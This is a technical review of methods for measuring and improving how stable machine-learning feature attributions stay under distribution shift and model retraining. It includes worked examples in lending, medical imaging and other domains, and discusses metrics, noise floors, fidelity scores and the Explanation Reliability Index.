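# Keeping feature attributions stable under distribution shift: training methods, measurement and trade-offs

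## What feature attributions are and why they change when data shift

A feature attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each feature of an input contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The features may be the fields of a loan application, the words of a sentence or the pixels of a photograph. For images, people usually draw the scores over the picture as a heatmap, called a saliency map. Engineers use attributions to debug models, and banks and hospitals use them to give reasons for a decision.

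The scores can change when a model is applied to data unlike its training data (distribution shift) or when engineers retrain it on newer data, even if its predictions stay correct. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that tells a rejected applicant that low salary was the main reason. The applicant finds a better-paid job, but in the meantime the bank has retrained its model, and credit score now matters most. The applicant may well be rejected again after doing what the explanation suggested.

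### Methods for computing the scores

Write x = (x₁, …, x_d) for the input, f(x) for the model's output (for a classifier, the score of one class) and φᵢ for the attribution of feature i. The simplest method is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as feature i moves a little:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient attribution takes one backward pass through the network. Its main weakness is saturation, where a very important feature can get a score near zero because f is locally flat.

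Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with saturation by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′ (a black image, say) to x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, but they depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), where two baselines produce different attributions and neither is a mistake. The baseline (0, 0) gives (½, ½), while (1, 0) gives (0, 1) because only x₂ differs between that baseline and the input.

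SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

φᵢ = average over ε of ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

This average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, though that is not true of versions that average absolute values. A larger σ makes the scores steadier, but they then describe the neighbourhood of x more than x itself.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) is for convolutional image networks, whose layers output stacks of grids, or feature maps, Aᵏ. It weights each map in the last convolutional layer by its average gradient wₖ and adds the maps up:

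score at position (i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ · Aᵏᵢⱼ), where wₖ = average over positions of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

The result is a coarse map of regions. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are relatives with different weights.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

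The sum runs over all subsets S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected output given only the features in S. The result is the average change in expected output when feature i is revealed, if the features are revealed one at a time in random order. An exact calculation needs 2^d values of v, so software usually samples or exploits the structure of tree models. The expected output can be interventional, which means filling in the missing features from reference data regardless of the features already present, or conditional, which accounts for the correlations between them.

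LIME switches parts of the input off at random, records the outputs, and fits a simple model g to them:

g = the minimiser of Σ_z π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an on/off pattern, x_z is the input with the "off" parts replaced, π(z) is a weight that is larger for patterns closer to the original, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. When g is linear, its coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee proved that these coefficients equal the Shapley values for one particular π and no penalty.

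Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image models, need separate treatment. Their attention layers mix information between tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image), and the attention weights look like a ready-made attribution. But attention weights are not specific to any class and leave out the rest of the network, as Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, point out. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed:

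Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

Here, z is an activation, w is a weight, R is the relevance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the bias terms absorb.

Attention breaks this rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) restores the total by renormalising, and then combines relevance with attention gradients. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors and uses gradient times input for the softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) lays out these rules side by side. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses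 AttnLRP in training, by optimising a model's AttnLRP maps directly.

These methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5.

### Kinds of shift, and what ordinary training leaves open

Let P(x) be the distribution of inputs and P(y | x) the distribution of labels given an input. In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from coughs. The training recordings come from quiet hospital rooms, but people then use the model on their phones, with background noise and half the cough missing. In a concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. Mougan Navarro's example is a city-centre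 flat whose price falls in the pandemic although the flat is the same. Unlabelled data can reveal a covariate shift, but detecting a concept shift requires labels.

Two more terms describe where the change comes from. In a subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same but their proportions change, as when a clinic trains a model mostly on patients under forty and then opens a branch in a retirement town. In a domain shift, the data come from a new source, such as another hospital's X-ray scanner. These categories overlap with the other two. For example, suppose most training photographs of cows show grass and most of camels show sand, and the test set reverses the proportions. Cows on grass look the same as before, but grass no longer predicts "cow". A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift, as grass does here, is called spurious.

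Ordinary training does nothing in particular to avoid such features. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

minimise (1/n) Σₖ ℓ(f_θ(xₖ), yₖ)

A regulariser is a term, λ·Ω(θ), added to the training loss to penalise some solutions more than others, with λ setting its strength. Weight decay, for instance, uses Ω(θ) = ‖θ‖², the sum of squared parameters. An attribution regulariser depends on the model's attributions.

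A toy case shows why adding a term to the loss can matter. Take f(x) = a·x₁ + b·x₂ and suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. Only the sum a + b affects the loss, so (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) fit equally well but have different input gradients. Plain gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at each step, so a − b stays at its random initial value and the attribution depends partly on the random seed. Weight decay drives a and b to the same value, which makes the result reproducible. But if x₂ is spurious and stops matching x₁ after the shift, half the model's weight is on the wrong feature. A regulariser selects one of many models that fit, and whether that model is a good one depends on what the penalty encodes.

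### Three causes of a changed attribution

An attribution depends on a model and an input, so either can be responsible when it changes.

Sometimes the model is fixed and the input is new. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fixed model built from isolation trees, a kind of anomaly detector, through successive time windows of drifting data. The ranking of features mostly persisted, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows, while the scores slowly spread out over secondary features. (Neighbouring windows are a fairly gentle comparison, since small steps can add up.)

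An adversary can also choose the new input, searching for a tiny perturbation δ that leaves the prediction unchanged but changes the attribution as much as possible. For the input gradient, the change is roughly H·δ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. H describes the model's curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. One possible guarantee is ‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖, but in practice raw gradients do not satisfy it for any useful L. Even a guarantee that holds for tiny δ may be of little use for a natural shift, such as the change from a hospital recording to a phone recording, because that change is not tiny and was not chosen to be the worst case.

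Attributions for the same input can also change when a model is retrained, even if the data haven't shifted. *RoSHAP* (2026) starts from the observation that changing only the random seed, train–test split or fitting procedure can produce substantially different attributions and feature rankings. So if a team retrains a model after a shift and its attributions change, the team can't yet conclude that the shift caused the change.

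The literature mixes up these causes. Meyer and colleagues complain in a footnote that authors use "robustness" and "stability" inconsistently, and they reserve "stability" for cases where the model changes. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews definitions of stability that concern similar inputs, then uses the same word for variation across repeated runs. Studies of one cause are also cited as evidence for another. Elangovan and Ting's *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026) is about fine-tuning. It cites, among others, a 2019 paper by Ghorbani and colleagues to support the claim that attribution maps are sensitive to a model's parameters and optimisation, but that paper studied attacks on the inputs of fixed networks.

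The toy model above shows that this inference fails in general. A linear model has zero curvature, so perturbing the input cannot change its gradient. But retraining it from another seed, with x₁ and x₂ still equal in the data, can change the gradient from nearly (2, 0) to nearly (0, 2). The causes may be linked in some cases (Meyer and colleagues find that lower curvature also makes attributions more stable under retraining), but each link needs its own evidence. "Stability across inputs" will mean stability of one fixed model's attributions as the input changes, and "stability across model updates" will mean stability of the attributions for one input as the model changes.

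### A linear model, worked through

The model is still f(x) = a·x₁ + b·x₂, but x₁ and x₂ are now ordinary features with means μ₁ and μ₂ in the reference data. The model's gradient is (a, b) at every input.

For the Shapley value of x₁, take the interventional version and reveal the features in both possible orders. If x₁ comes first, the expected output goes from a·μ₁ + b·μ₂ to a·x₁ + b·μ₂. If it comes second, the output goes from a·μ₁ + b·x₂ to a·x₁ + b·x₂. The difference is a(x₁ − μ₁) both times, so

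φ₁ = a(x₁ − μ₁) and φ₂ = b(x₂ − μ₂)

Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for linear models with independent features. Some numbers make the consequences easier to see:

| Situation | Model (a, b) | Input | Reference means | Output | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (2, 1) | (4, 6) | (3, 3) | 14 | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| New input | (2, 1) | (6, 3) | (3, 3) | 15 | (2, 1) | (6, 0) |
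| New reference data | (2, 1) | (4, 6) | (1, 5) | 14 | (2, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Retrained model | (0.5, 2) | (4, 6) | (3, 3) | 14 | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 6) |

In the "new reference data" row, the model, the input and the prediction are the same as at the start, but the most important feature has switched from x₂ to x₁. A monitoring system that refreshes its reference sample every month will report changes of this kind. They reflect real changes in how the applicant compares with the population, but give no information about the model.

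Conditional Shapley values can change even when the feature means do not. If the features are jointly Gaussian with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the starting scores of (2, 3) become (0.75, 4.25). A covariate shift that changes only the correlation between features would therefore change the explanation. Integrated Gradients gives a(x₁ − x′₁), which depends on the input but not on the population, unless the baseline comes from that population.

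Whether an attribution is stable therefore depends on the attribution method. This is also true in real networks. Elangovan and Ting fine-tuned three chest X-ray classifiers and measured how much the highlighted regions before and after fine-tuning overlapped, with 1 for a perfect match. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 (0.777 against 0.699), but under Grad-CAM++ it looked less stable (0.643 against 0.690).

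### When an attribution ought to change

Attributions often change for good reason, and keeping them steady can then make either the explanation or the model wrong. In the earlier example of the city-centre flat, a good price model gives central location a large weight before the pandemic. Afterwards buyers care less about location, and a model that has learned this from new sales gives it a smaller weight. An explanation that still put location first by the old margin would misdescribe the new model. If a stability penalty had instead held the old weight in place during retraining, the explanation would describe the model correctly, but the model would overstate the effect of location on price.

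The rejected loan applicant is a harder case because the change in attributions has two possible explanations. Income and credit score may have been interchangeable in the data, and the retrained model just happened to switch from one to the other. The change would then be arbitrary, and the bank could have spared the applicant from it without losing accuracy. Alternatively, credit score may have become the better predictor of default, in which case the old advice was out of date and repeating it would mislead people. Telling the two apart requires labelled data from after the shift, as well as the attributions.

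*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that the order of features by SHAP importance stayed the same between two human cell lines measured on the same day, but became less consistent between day 2 and day 7 within one line. The study attributes this to a change in the relation between the features and the training signal. If so, the attributions should have changed. There were only two features, so the order shows only which one ranked higher.

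Some interventions are meant to change attributions. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, fixing it should change its saliency maps.

A method that ignores the model can easily produce perfectly stable attributions. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, comes close. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, and the guided-backpropagation maps looked much the same as before. Such maps would score very well on a test of stability across model updates.

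## Deciding which stability is wanted and measuring it

A stability score measures how alike two attributions are. Which two attributions to compare, and what counts as alike, depends on what people do with the explanation. A sensible order of work is:

1. State the use: who reads the attribution, and what they do next.
2. Choose the comparison, which may be one model on two inputs or two models on one input.
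3. Choose a metric that responds to the changes the reader would care about.
4. Measure the noise floor, which is the change that appears when only random seeds differ.
5. Put a fidelity score next to every stability score. Fidelity is the degree to which the features an attribution ranks highest really drive the model's output.

A rejected loan applicant acts on the bank's reasons months later, so the bank should compare the attributions its old and new models give for that applicant's data. The comparison is harder for a hospital that buys a new scanner and keeps its classifier, because it has one model and two populations of images.

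Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about when they consider two explanations to disagree. Twenty-one looked at the set of top features, usually the top five to ten. Nineteen looked at the sign of each contribution, 18 at the order of the top features, and 16 at the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought that raw values from different methods are not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. This objection does not apply when a team uses the same method before and after an update, so distances between raw values are then also worth measuring.

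### Scores for comparing two attributions

Let a and b be two attributions over the same d features. Two common scores use the raw values:

normalised L2 distance = ‖a − b‖₂ / ‖a‖₂

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂)

If a retrained model doubles every attribution, the cosine stays at 1, but the normalised distance goes from 0 to 1. The distance is therefore better when the size of the attributions matters, and the cosine when only their proportions do. With either measure, large attributions for a few features can hide changes in all the others.

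Other scores use ranks. Let T_a and T_b be the sets of the k features with the largest magnitudes in a and b:

top-k overlap = |T_a ∩ T_b| / k

The top-k sets of two random rankings of d features have an average overlap of k/d, so an overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing d. With six features, any two top-5 sets share at least four, so their overlap is always at least 0.8.

Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of features. If C pairs are in the same order in a and b, D pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

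τ = (C − D) / (d(d − 1)/2)

Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1. It weights every pair of features equally, which is a problem for images, where most pixels have scores near zero and their order is mostly noise. Krishna and colleagues also define pairwise rank agreement, which counts only pairs from a list of features the user picks. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses the same family of measures, while *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) adds Euclidean distances when it compares explanation methods across many models.

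None of these rank scores includes the sign. Meyer and colleagues use three that do:

- Sign agreement is the number of features that are in both top-k sets with the same sign, divided by k.
- Consistent direction of contribution is 1 if every feature in either top-k set has the same sign in a and b, and 0 otherwise.
- Signed-set agreement is 1 if the two top-k sets are identical and every feature in them has the same sign in a and b, and 0 otherwise.

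The last two are either 0 or 1 for each input, so people report their average over a test set. The choice of metric can matter a lot. On one loan dataset, LIME and SHAP had almost the same top-3 sign agreement after retraining (0.63 and 0.64) but very different consistency of direction (0.45 and 0.91).

### A worked example

Suppose a bank explains one rejection with its old model (a) and again after retraining (b). Positive scores count towards rejection.

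| Feature | a (old model) | b (new model) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Time in current job | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Savings | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Recent loan applications | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Loan term | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The scores disagree about how much has changed:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised L2 distance | 0.440 / 0.596 | 0.74 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.2436 / (0.596 × 0.570) | 0.72 |
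| Kendall's tau on magnitudes | (6 − 4) / 10 | 0.2 |
| Kendall's tau on signed values | (8 − 2) / 10 | 0.6 |
| Top-2 overlap | debt is the only shared feature | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement, top 2 | debt has the same sign | 0.5 |
| Consistent direction, top 2 | time in job changes sign | 0 |
| Signed-set agreement, top 2 | the sets differ | 0 |

The cosine is fairly high because debt alone contributes 0.225 of the 0.2436 in the numerator. But if the bank gives each applicant two reasons, this applicant would have been told "debt and time in current job", and time in current job now counts slightly in their favour. For them, the informative measure is signed-set agreement, which is 0.

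If the new score for time in job had been +0.05, the consistency of direction would have been 1 and the signed-set agreement still 0. The old reasons would no longer be the top two, but each would still count against the applicant. Whether that is good enough depends on what the bank promised. Kendall's tau also has two values here, one for ranking magnitudes and one for ranking signed values, so a reported "rank correlation" is ambiguous unless the report specifies which was ranked.

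These are reasonable defaults:

| Use | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given to an applicant | Old and new model, same applicant | Signed-set agreement, with k equal to the number of reasons |
| Checking that old advice still points the right way | Old and new model, same applicant | Consistent direction of contribution |
| A ranked list of features for an audit | Old and new model, same cases | Top-k overlap, or Kendall's tau if d is small |
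| A breakdown of a price into amounts | Old and new model, same flat | Normalised L2 distance |
| A heatmap beside a medical scan | One model, original and altered scan | Cosine similarity, or overlap of the highlighted regions |
| Resistance to deliberate manipulation | One model, worst perturbation found | Worst-case attribution change |

### Worst cases near one input

The last row of the table needs a search over many inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, added faint noise to a handwritten digit. The network's predicted probability moved by at most 0.0001, yet the explanations from several popular methods changed visibly. To put a number on this, they use a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in attribution per unit of change in the input:

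L̂(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The worst-case attribution change, also called max-sensitivity, leaves out the division:

M(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂

For f(x) = x² the input gradient is 2x, so L̂ is 2 everywhere and M is 2ε. M measures how far an attacker with a budget of ε can move the explanation, so it is meaningless unless ε is given.

Both are maxima, and searching for them only gives a lower bound. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched with gradients where they could and used black-box optimisation elsewhere, with 40 function calls for LIME, which is slow, and 200 for the other methods. Fewer calls make a method look more stable than it is. Sampling noise has the opposite effect, because two runs of LIME on the same x give different answers, so the ratio in L̂ grows without limit as x′ approaches x. It is safer to fix the explainer's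 seed during the search or require a minimum distance between x and x′.

They also define a weaker version that takes x′ only from real data points within ε of x. This makes sense for tabular data with categories, where an input halfway between "married" and "single" does not exist. It is of little use for photographs, since a test set rarely has two images that close together.

A high L̂ may mean that the attribution method is unstable, or that the model is erratic and the method describes it accurately. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that a robustness metric should separate the two cases, so that it does not penalise a method for correctly describing a badly trained network. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* reviews a partial remedy, which is to divide the change in attribution by the change in the model's output or internal representation instead of the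 change in its input. A large change in attribution then raises the ratio less if the model's behaviour also changed a lot.

### The noise floor

Changing only the random seed can change a model's attributions, so a top-5 overlap of 0.7 after a data shift means little without the overlap between two models trained on the same data. That baseline should include every source of randomness that varies in the real comparison.

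One source is the explainer itself. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* runs each method 50 times on each input and estimates the distribution of every feature's score. It then measures how separate two features' distributions p and q are:

separation = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The separation between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair of features in the top k has a separation of at least a given threshold.

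In the bank's old explanation, recent loan applications scored 0.06 and loan term 0.04. Suppose each score varies between runs independently and normally, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Roughly one run in four then reverses their order. Debt and time in current job are ten standard deviations apart and almost never swap. The bank can therefore defend its top two reasons, but not the order of the last two.

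The size of this noise depends on the data as well as the method. With a random forest, SHAP gave practically identical scores in every run on two of the study's four datasets, while the scores overlapped more on the other two.

Attributions also vary with the choice of training data. *RoSHAP* estimates this variation by repeating the analysis on bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the data. It leaves randomness in the model itself to future work, so its intervals are too narrow for a team that also changes the training seed.

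To account for variation from the training seed, a team can train five models on the old data and five on the new, all with different seeds, and explain the same test inputs with each. This gives 20 pairs of models trained on the same dataset and 25 pairs trained on different ones. If attributions differ no more across datasets than within them, the team has found no effect of the shift. The pairs are not independent, because each model appears in nine of them, so an ordinary t-test would overstate the evidence. A permutation test avoids this problem by comparing the real split with every way to divide the ten models into two groups of five. There are 126 such splits, so if the real one gives the largest gap between across-group and within-group differences, p is 1/126, or about 0.008.

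Meyer and colleagues instead give the original and retrained models the same random initialisation, which is a good way to isolate the effect of the data. But if a bank draws a new seed every time it retrains, its applicants' attributions will change with both the data and the seed, and a score from matched seeds will overstate their stability.

### Fidelity scores

Stability scores compare attributions with each other and never with the model. Fidelity scores fill that gap by removing features and watching the output. Let T be the top k features, x∖T the input with those features replaced by neutral values, and x_T the input with only those features kept:

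comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖T)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x_T)

Comprehensiveness should be large, because removing the important features should lower the output. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be close to zero, because the important features alone should nearly reproduce the output.

Deletion and insertion curves do the same without fixing k. For a deletion curve, one removes features from the highest-scoring to the lowest and plots the output after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order. The usual summary is the average height:

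deletion score = (1/(d + 1)) · Σⱼ f(x without its top j features), for j = 0, …, d

A good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. In a related check, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola correlate each feature's relevance with the drop in predicted probability when they obscure that feature.

The bank example shows why both kinds of score are necessary. Suppose the new model adds up the contributions in b, so its output is 0.66 and removing a feature subtracts that feature's contribution. The bank could explain this model honestly with b, or it could keep sending the old explanation a.

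| Explanation of the new model | Agreement with last month | Top two features | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh (b) | Cosine 0.72 | Debt, recent applications | 0.77 | −0.11 |
| Stale (a) | Cosine 1 | Debt, time in job | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The stale explanation wins on stability and loses on both measures of fidelity.

Fidelity scores can also mislead, because a photograph with a blacked-out patch is unlike anything in the training data. The model's output may fall because the image is strange rather than because an important feature is gone. The scores also depend on the neutral value that replaces the removed features, such as black, the mean colour or a blur. Two scores are comparable only if they use the same removal rule, and every comparison should include a random removal order as a baseline.

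### Natural shift has no before and after

When a model changes, the same applicant can be run through the old and new versions, and when an attacker perturbs an image, the original is still available for comparison. A natural shift offers no such pair. For example, a photograph of a cow on a beach has no matching photograph of the same cow in the same pose on grass. The cosine similarity between the saliency maps of two unrelated cow photographs mostly measures whether the cows stand in the same place in the frame.

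The most direct way around this is to construct the twin by editing the original input, for example by pasting the cow onto another background or adding street noise to a quiet recording of a cough. All the scores above then apply. If the edit moves or flips the object, that change must be reversed in the attribution map before the comparison. The result holds only for the chosen edit, and adding street noise does not reproduce a recording with half the cough missing. Real pairs, such as scans of the same patient on both scanners, are better but expensive.

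Another option is to compare the mean attribution of each feature on the old data with its mean on the new data. This needs no pairs, but each feature must mean the same thing in every input, as "income" does. The pixel in row 40, column 90 can show different things in different images, so for images one would average over named regions such as "animal" and "background".

Mixed samples are a third possibility. Take an old input x and a new one x′, blend them, and check whether the attribution blends too:

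φ(λx + (1 − λ)x′) ≈ λφ(x) + (1 − λ)φ(x′), with λ between 0 and 1

The two sides are equal for a linear model with gradient × input, but not for f = x₁·x₂. There, gradient × input gives the attribution (0, 0) at both (2, 0) and (0, 2), but (1, 1) at their midpoint, (1, 1). The difference comes from a real interaction between the features, and the explanation is correct at all three points. Blended photographs also belong to neither distribution. Agreement on mixed samples may be a useful training signal, but it is weak evidence about behaviour on real shifted data.

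The remaining approach needs no pairs, because it measures fidelity separately on each distribution instead of comparing attributions. If deletion works well on the old test set but no better than a random order on the new one, the explanations are no longer trustworthy. Differences in the classifier's confidence can distort this measurement. A classifier that starts at 0.95 on familiar images and 0.60 on unfamiliar ones will tend to have a lower, seemingly better, deletion score on the unfamiliar ones. Dividing each curve by its starting value and comparing it with a random order on the same images largely corrects for this.

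Attribution maps can be equally faithful in two places even if the model relies on the cow in one and on the sand in the other. For images, it therefore works best to combine constructed pairs, which can reveal a change in what the model uses, with separate fidelity scores, which are measured on the real shift.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

In February 2026 Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a family of scores that covers most of these comparisons. Each component measures a drift Δ, a distance between attributions under one kind of change, and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1:

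ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

| Component | What changes |
|---|---|
| ERI-S | Small random noise on the input |
| ERI-R | One feature becomes a near copy of another |
| ERI-M | The model, from one checkpoint or seed to the next |
| ERI-T | The time step in a sequence |
| ERI-D | The distribution of inputs, from P to P′ |

ERI-D is the one that addresses natural shift, and it is a population average:

Δ_D = d( mean of φ(x) over P, mean of φ(x) over P′ )

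The paper proves that Δ_D ≤ L · W₁(P, P′) if the explanation satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the inputs would have to move to turn P into P′. The guarantee is useful only when L is known and small.

A bigger concern is what the average hides. Suppose a fixed classifier sees equal numbers of cows and camels, and each attribution is a pair (animal, background):

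| | Cows | Camels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old photographs | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| New photographs | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The classifier used to recognise cows by the animal and camels by the background, and now it does the reverse. Every explanation has changed completely, but Δ_D is 0 and ERI-D is a perfect 1. If ERI-D were computed for each class separately, with Euclidean distance, it would be 0.41.

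ERI-D can also fall when no animal's explanation has changed. If the explanations stay as they are in the top row but the share of cows rises from 50% to 90%, the average explanation moves to (0.9, 0.1) and ERI-D falls to 0.64.

ERI-D can also miss shifts when the attributions are Shapley values. For the linear model in the previous section, the Shapley value of x₁ was a(x₁ − μ₁), where μ₁ is the mean of x₁ in the reference data. If a team keeps updating the reference data to match the current population, this value averages zero both before and after the shift. With conditional Shapley values, the same is true of every model, because the average of a conditional expectation is the overall expectation. ERI-D is then exactly 1 whatever the shift. Keeping the old reference data helps, but in the linear case ERI-D still doesn't detect a shift that changes only the spread of the features or their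 correlation.

Averaging magnitudes instead of signed values removes some of the cancellation, and computing the score within each class or customer group removes more. A team can also compare the whole distribution of attributions, for example with a two-sample test.

Sengupta and colleagues describe ERI-D inconsistently. Their definition compares two means, but their analysis of how much computation it requires averages the distances between paired explanations, one from each distribution, and allows random pairing. These quantities differ even when nothing has shifted. When both sides use the old photographs, the difference of means is 0, but random pairing matches a cow with a camel half the time, which gives an average distance of 0.71 and a score of 0.59. Anyone who reports ERI-D should state which version they used.

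The paper's main experiments cover the four components other than ERI-D, using brain recordings, movement sensors, Norwegian electricity demand and small images. Its recommended summary score, a uniform average, also leaves out ERI-D, so a good overall score may contain no information about distribution shift.

Some of the reported numbers should be read with caution. The random baseline has a lower temporal drift than Integrated Gradients on all three datasets in the main comparison, and one drift value for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for an average of distances. The score also depends on the scale of the attributions. A drift of 1 gives a score of 0.5, but dividing every attribution by 100 raises the score for the same explanations to 0.99. Comparing methods therefore requires normalising the attributions first.

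The paper is more useful on sample size. If distances lie between 0 and 1, its formula implies that about 740 random draws are enough to estimate the average drift to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. (Its table says 600, which matches a one-sided bound.)

### A constant explainer scores perfectly

An explainer that returns the same vector for every input and every model, with an equal positive score for each feature, is perfectly stable, so no stability score can rule it out. Every distance between two of its attributions is 0, as are the local Lipschitz estimate, the worst-case change and the noise floor. The cosine, top-k overlap, Kendall's tau (with a fixed rule for ties), all three sign-aware scores and every component of the Explanation Reliability Index are 1.

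Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and test it by measuring how well each explainer's top-ranked features predicted the target. Gradient × input had a temporal reliability of only 0.21, but its features explained 87% of the variance. A constant explainer had a reliability of 1, but its features explained none of the variance. Another baseline, which always returned the average attribution, also had a reliability of 1, and its features explained 23%. They also show that a fixed vector of random numbers satisfies three of their four axioms. It fails only the axiom about redundant features, and a vector of equal scores satisfies that one too.

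The paper's own attribution method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction in every column of the main comparison, so its perfect scores are not evidence that it describes the model well.

One could try to ban constant explainers by requiring attributions to change whenever the output does. The paper states such a condition for some of its theorems:

d(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≥ c · |f(x) − f(x′)|, for some c > 0 and all x′ near x

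An explanation that meets the condition therefore cannot be stable where the model's output jumps. But the condition is too strict as a general test. The constant gradient (2, 1) of the earlier linear model, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, describes the model correctly but violates the condition, because the attribution stays the same when the output changes. The same constant (2, 1) would be a bad explanation for a model that relies on different features in different cases.

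Fidelity separates the two cases. An easy safeguard is to include the average attribution over the training set as a baseline in every comparison. This baseline is perfectly stable, but only as faithful as a single global ranking can be. If a supposedly stable method is no more faithful than the baseline, its explanations of individual predictions add nothing to the global ranking.

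## Making the explanation method more stable without retraining the model

The easiest way to get steadier attributions is to change the explainer and not the model. That is enough when the model behaves well on the new data and the instability comes from the explainer, as when two runs of LIME on the same input produce different attributions. If the model itself is erratic, a steadier explanation can hide that problem.

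*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proves that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model already has robust explanations. For a fragile model, averaging over nearby inputs makes the explanations more robust but can make them less faithful. The paper proves that SmoothGrad has this trade-off.

### Averaging over noisy copies

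SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N noisy copies of the input. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that the value this average approaches depends on the noise level σ, while N only determines how close it gets. If the gradient has a standard deviation of s between copies, the average has a standard deviation of s/√N between runs. With 50 copies, that is 14% of s, and halving it takes 200 copies. Each copy requires a backward pass, so people use few in practice, according to *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. If two runs on the same input disagree, the first remedy is a larger N.

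The function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(100x) shows the effect of σ in one dimension. The ripple moves the output by at most 0.01, but the gradient, 1 + cos(100x), swings between 0 and 2. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the cosine term by exp(−(100σ)²/2). At σ = 0.02 the averaged gradient stays between 0.86 and 1.14, and at σ = 0.05 it is 1 to five decimal places. In this case the averaging removes only the effect of the ripple, which is too small to matter. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) justifies SmoothGrad in the same way, arguing that if the derivative fluctuates sharply at small scales, its local average is more meaningful than its value at one point.

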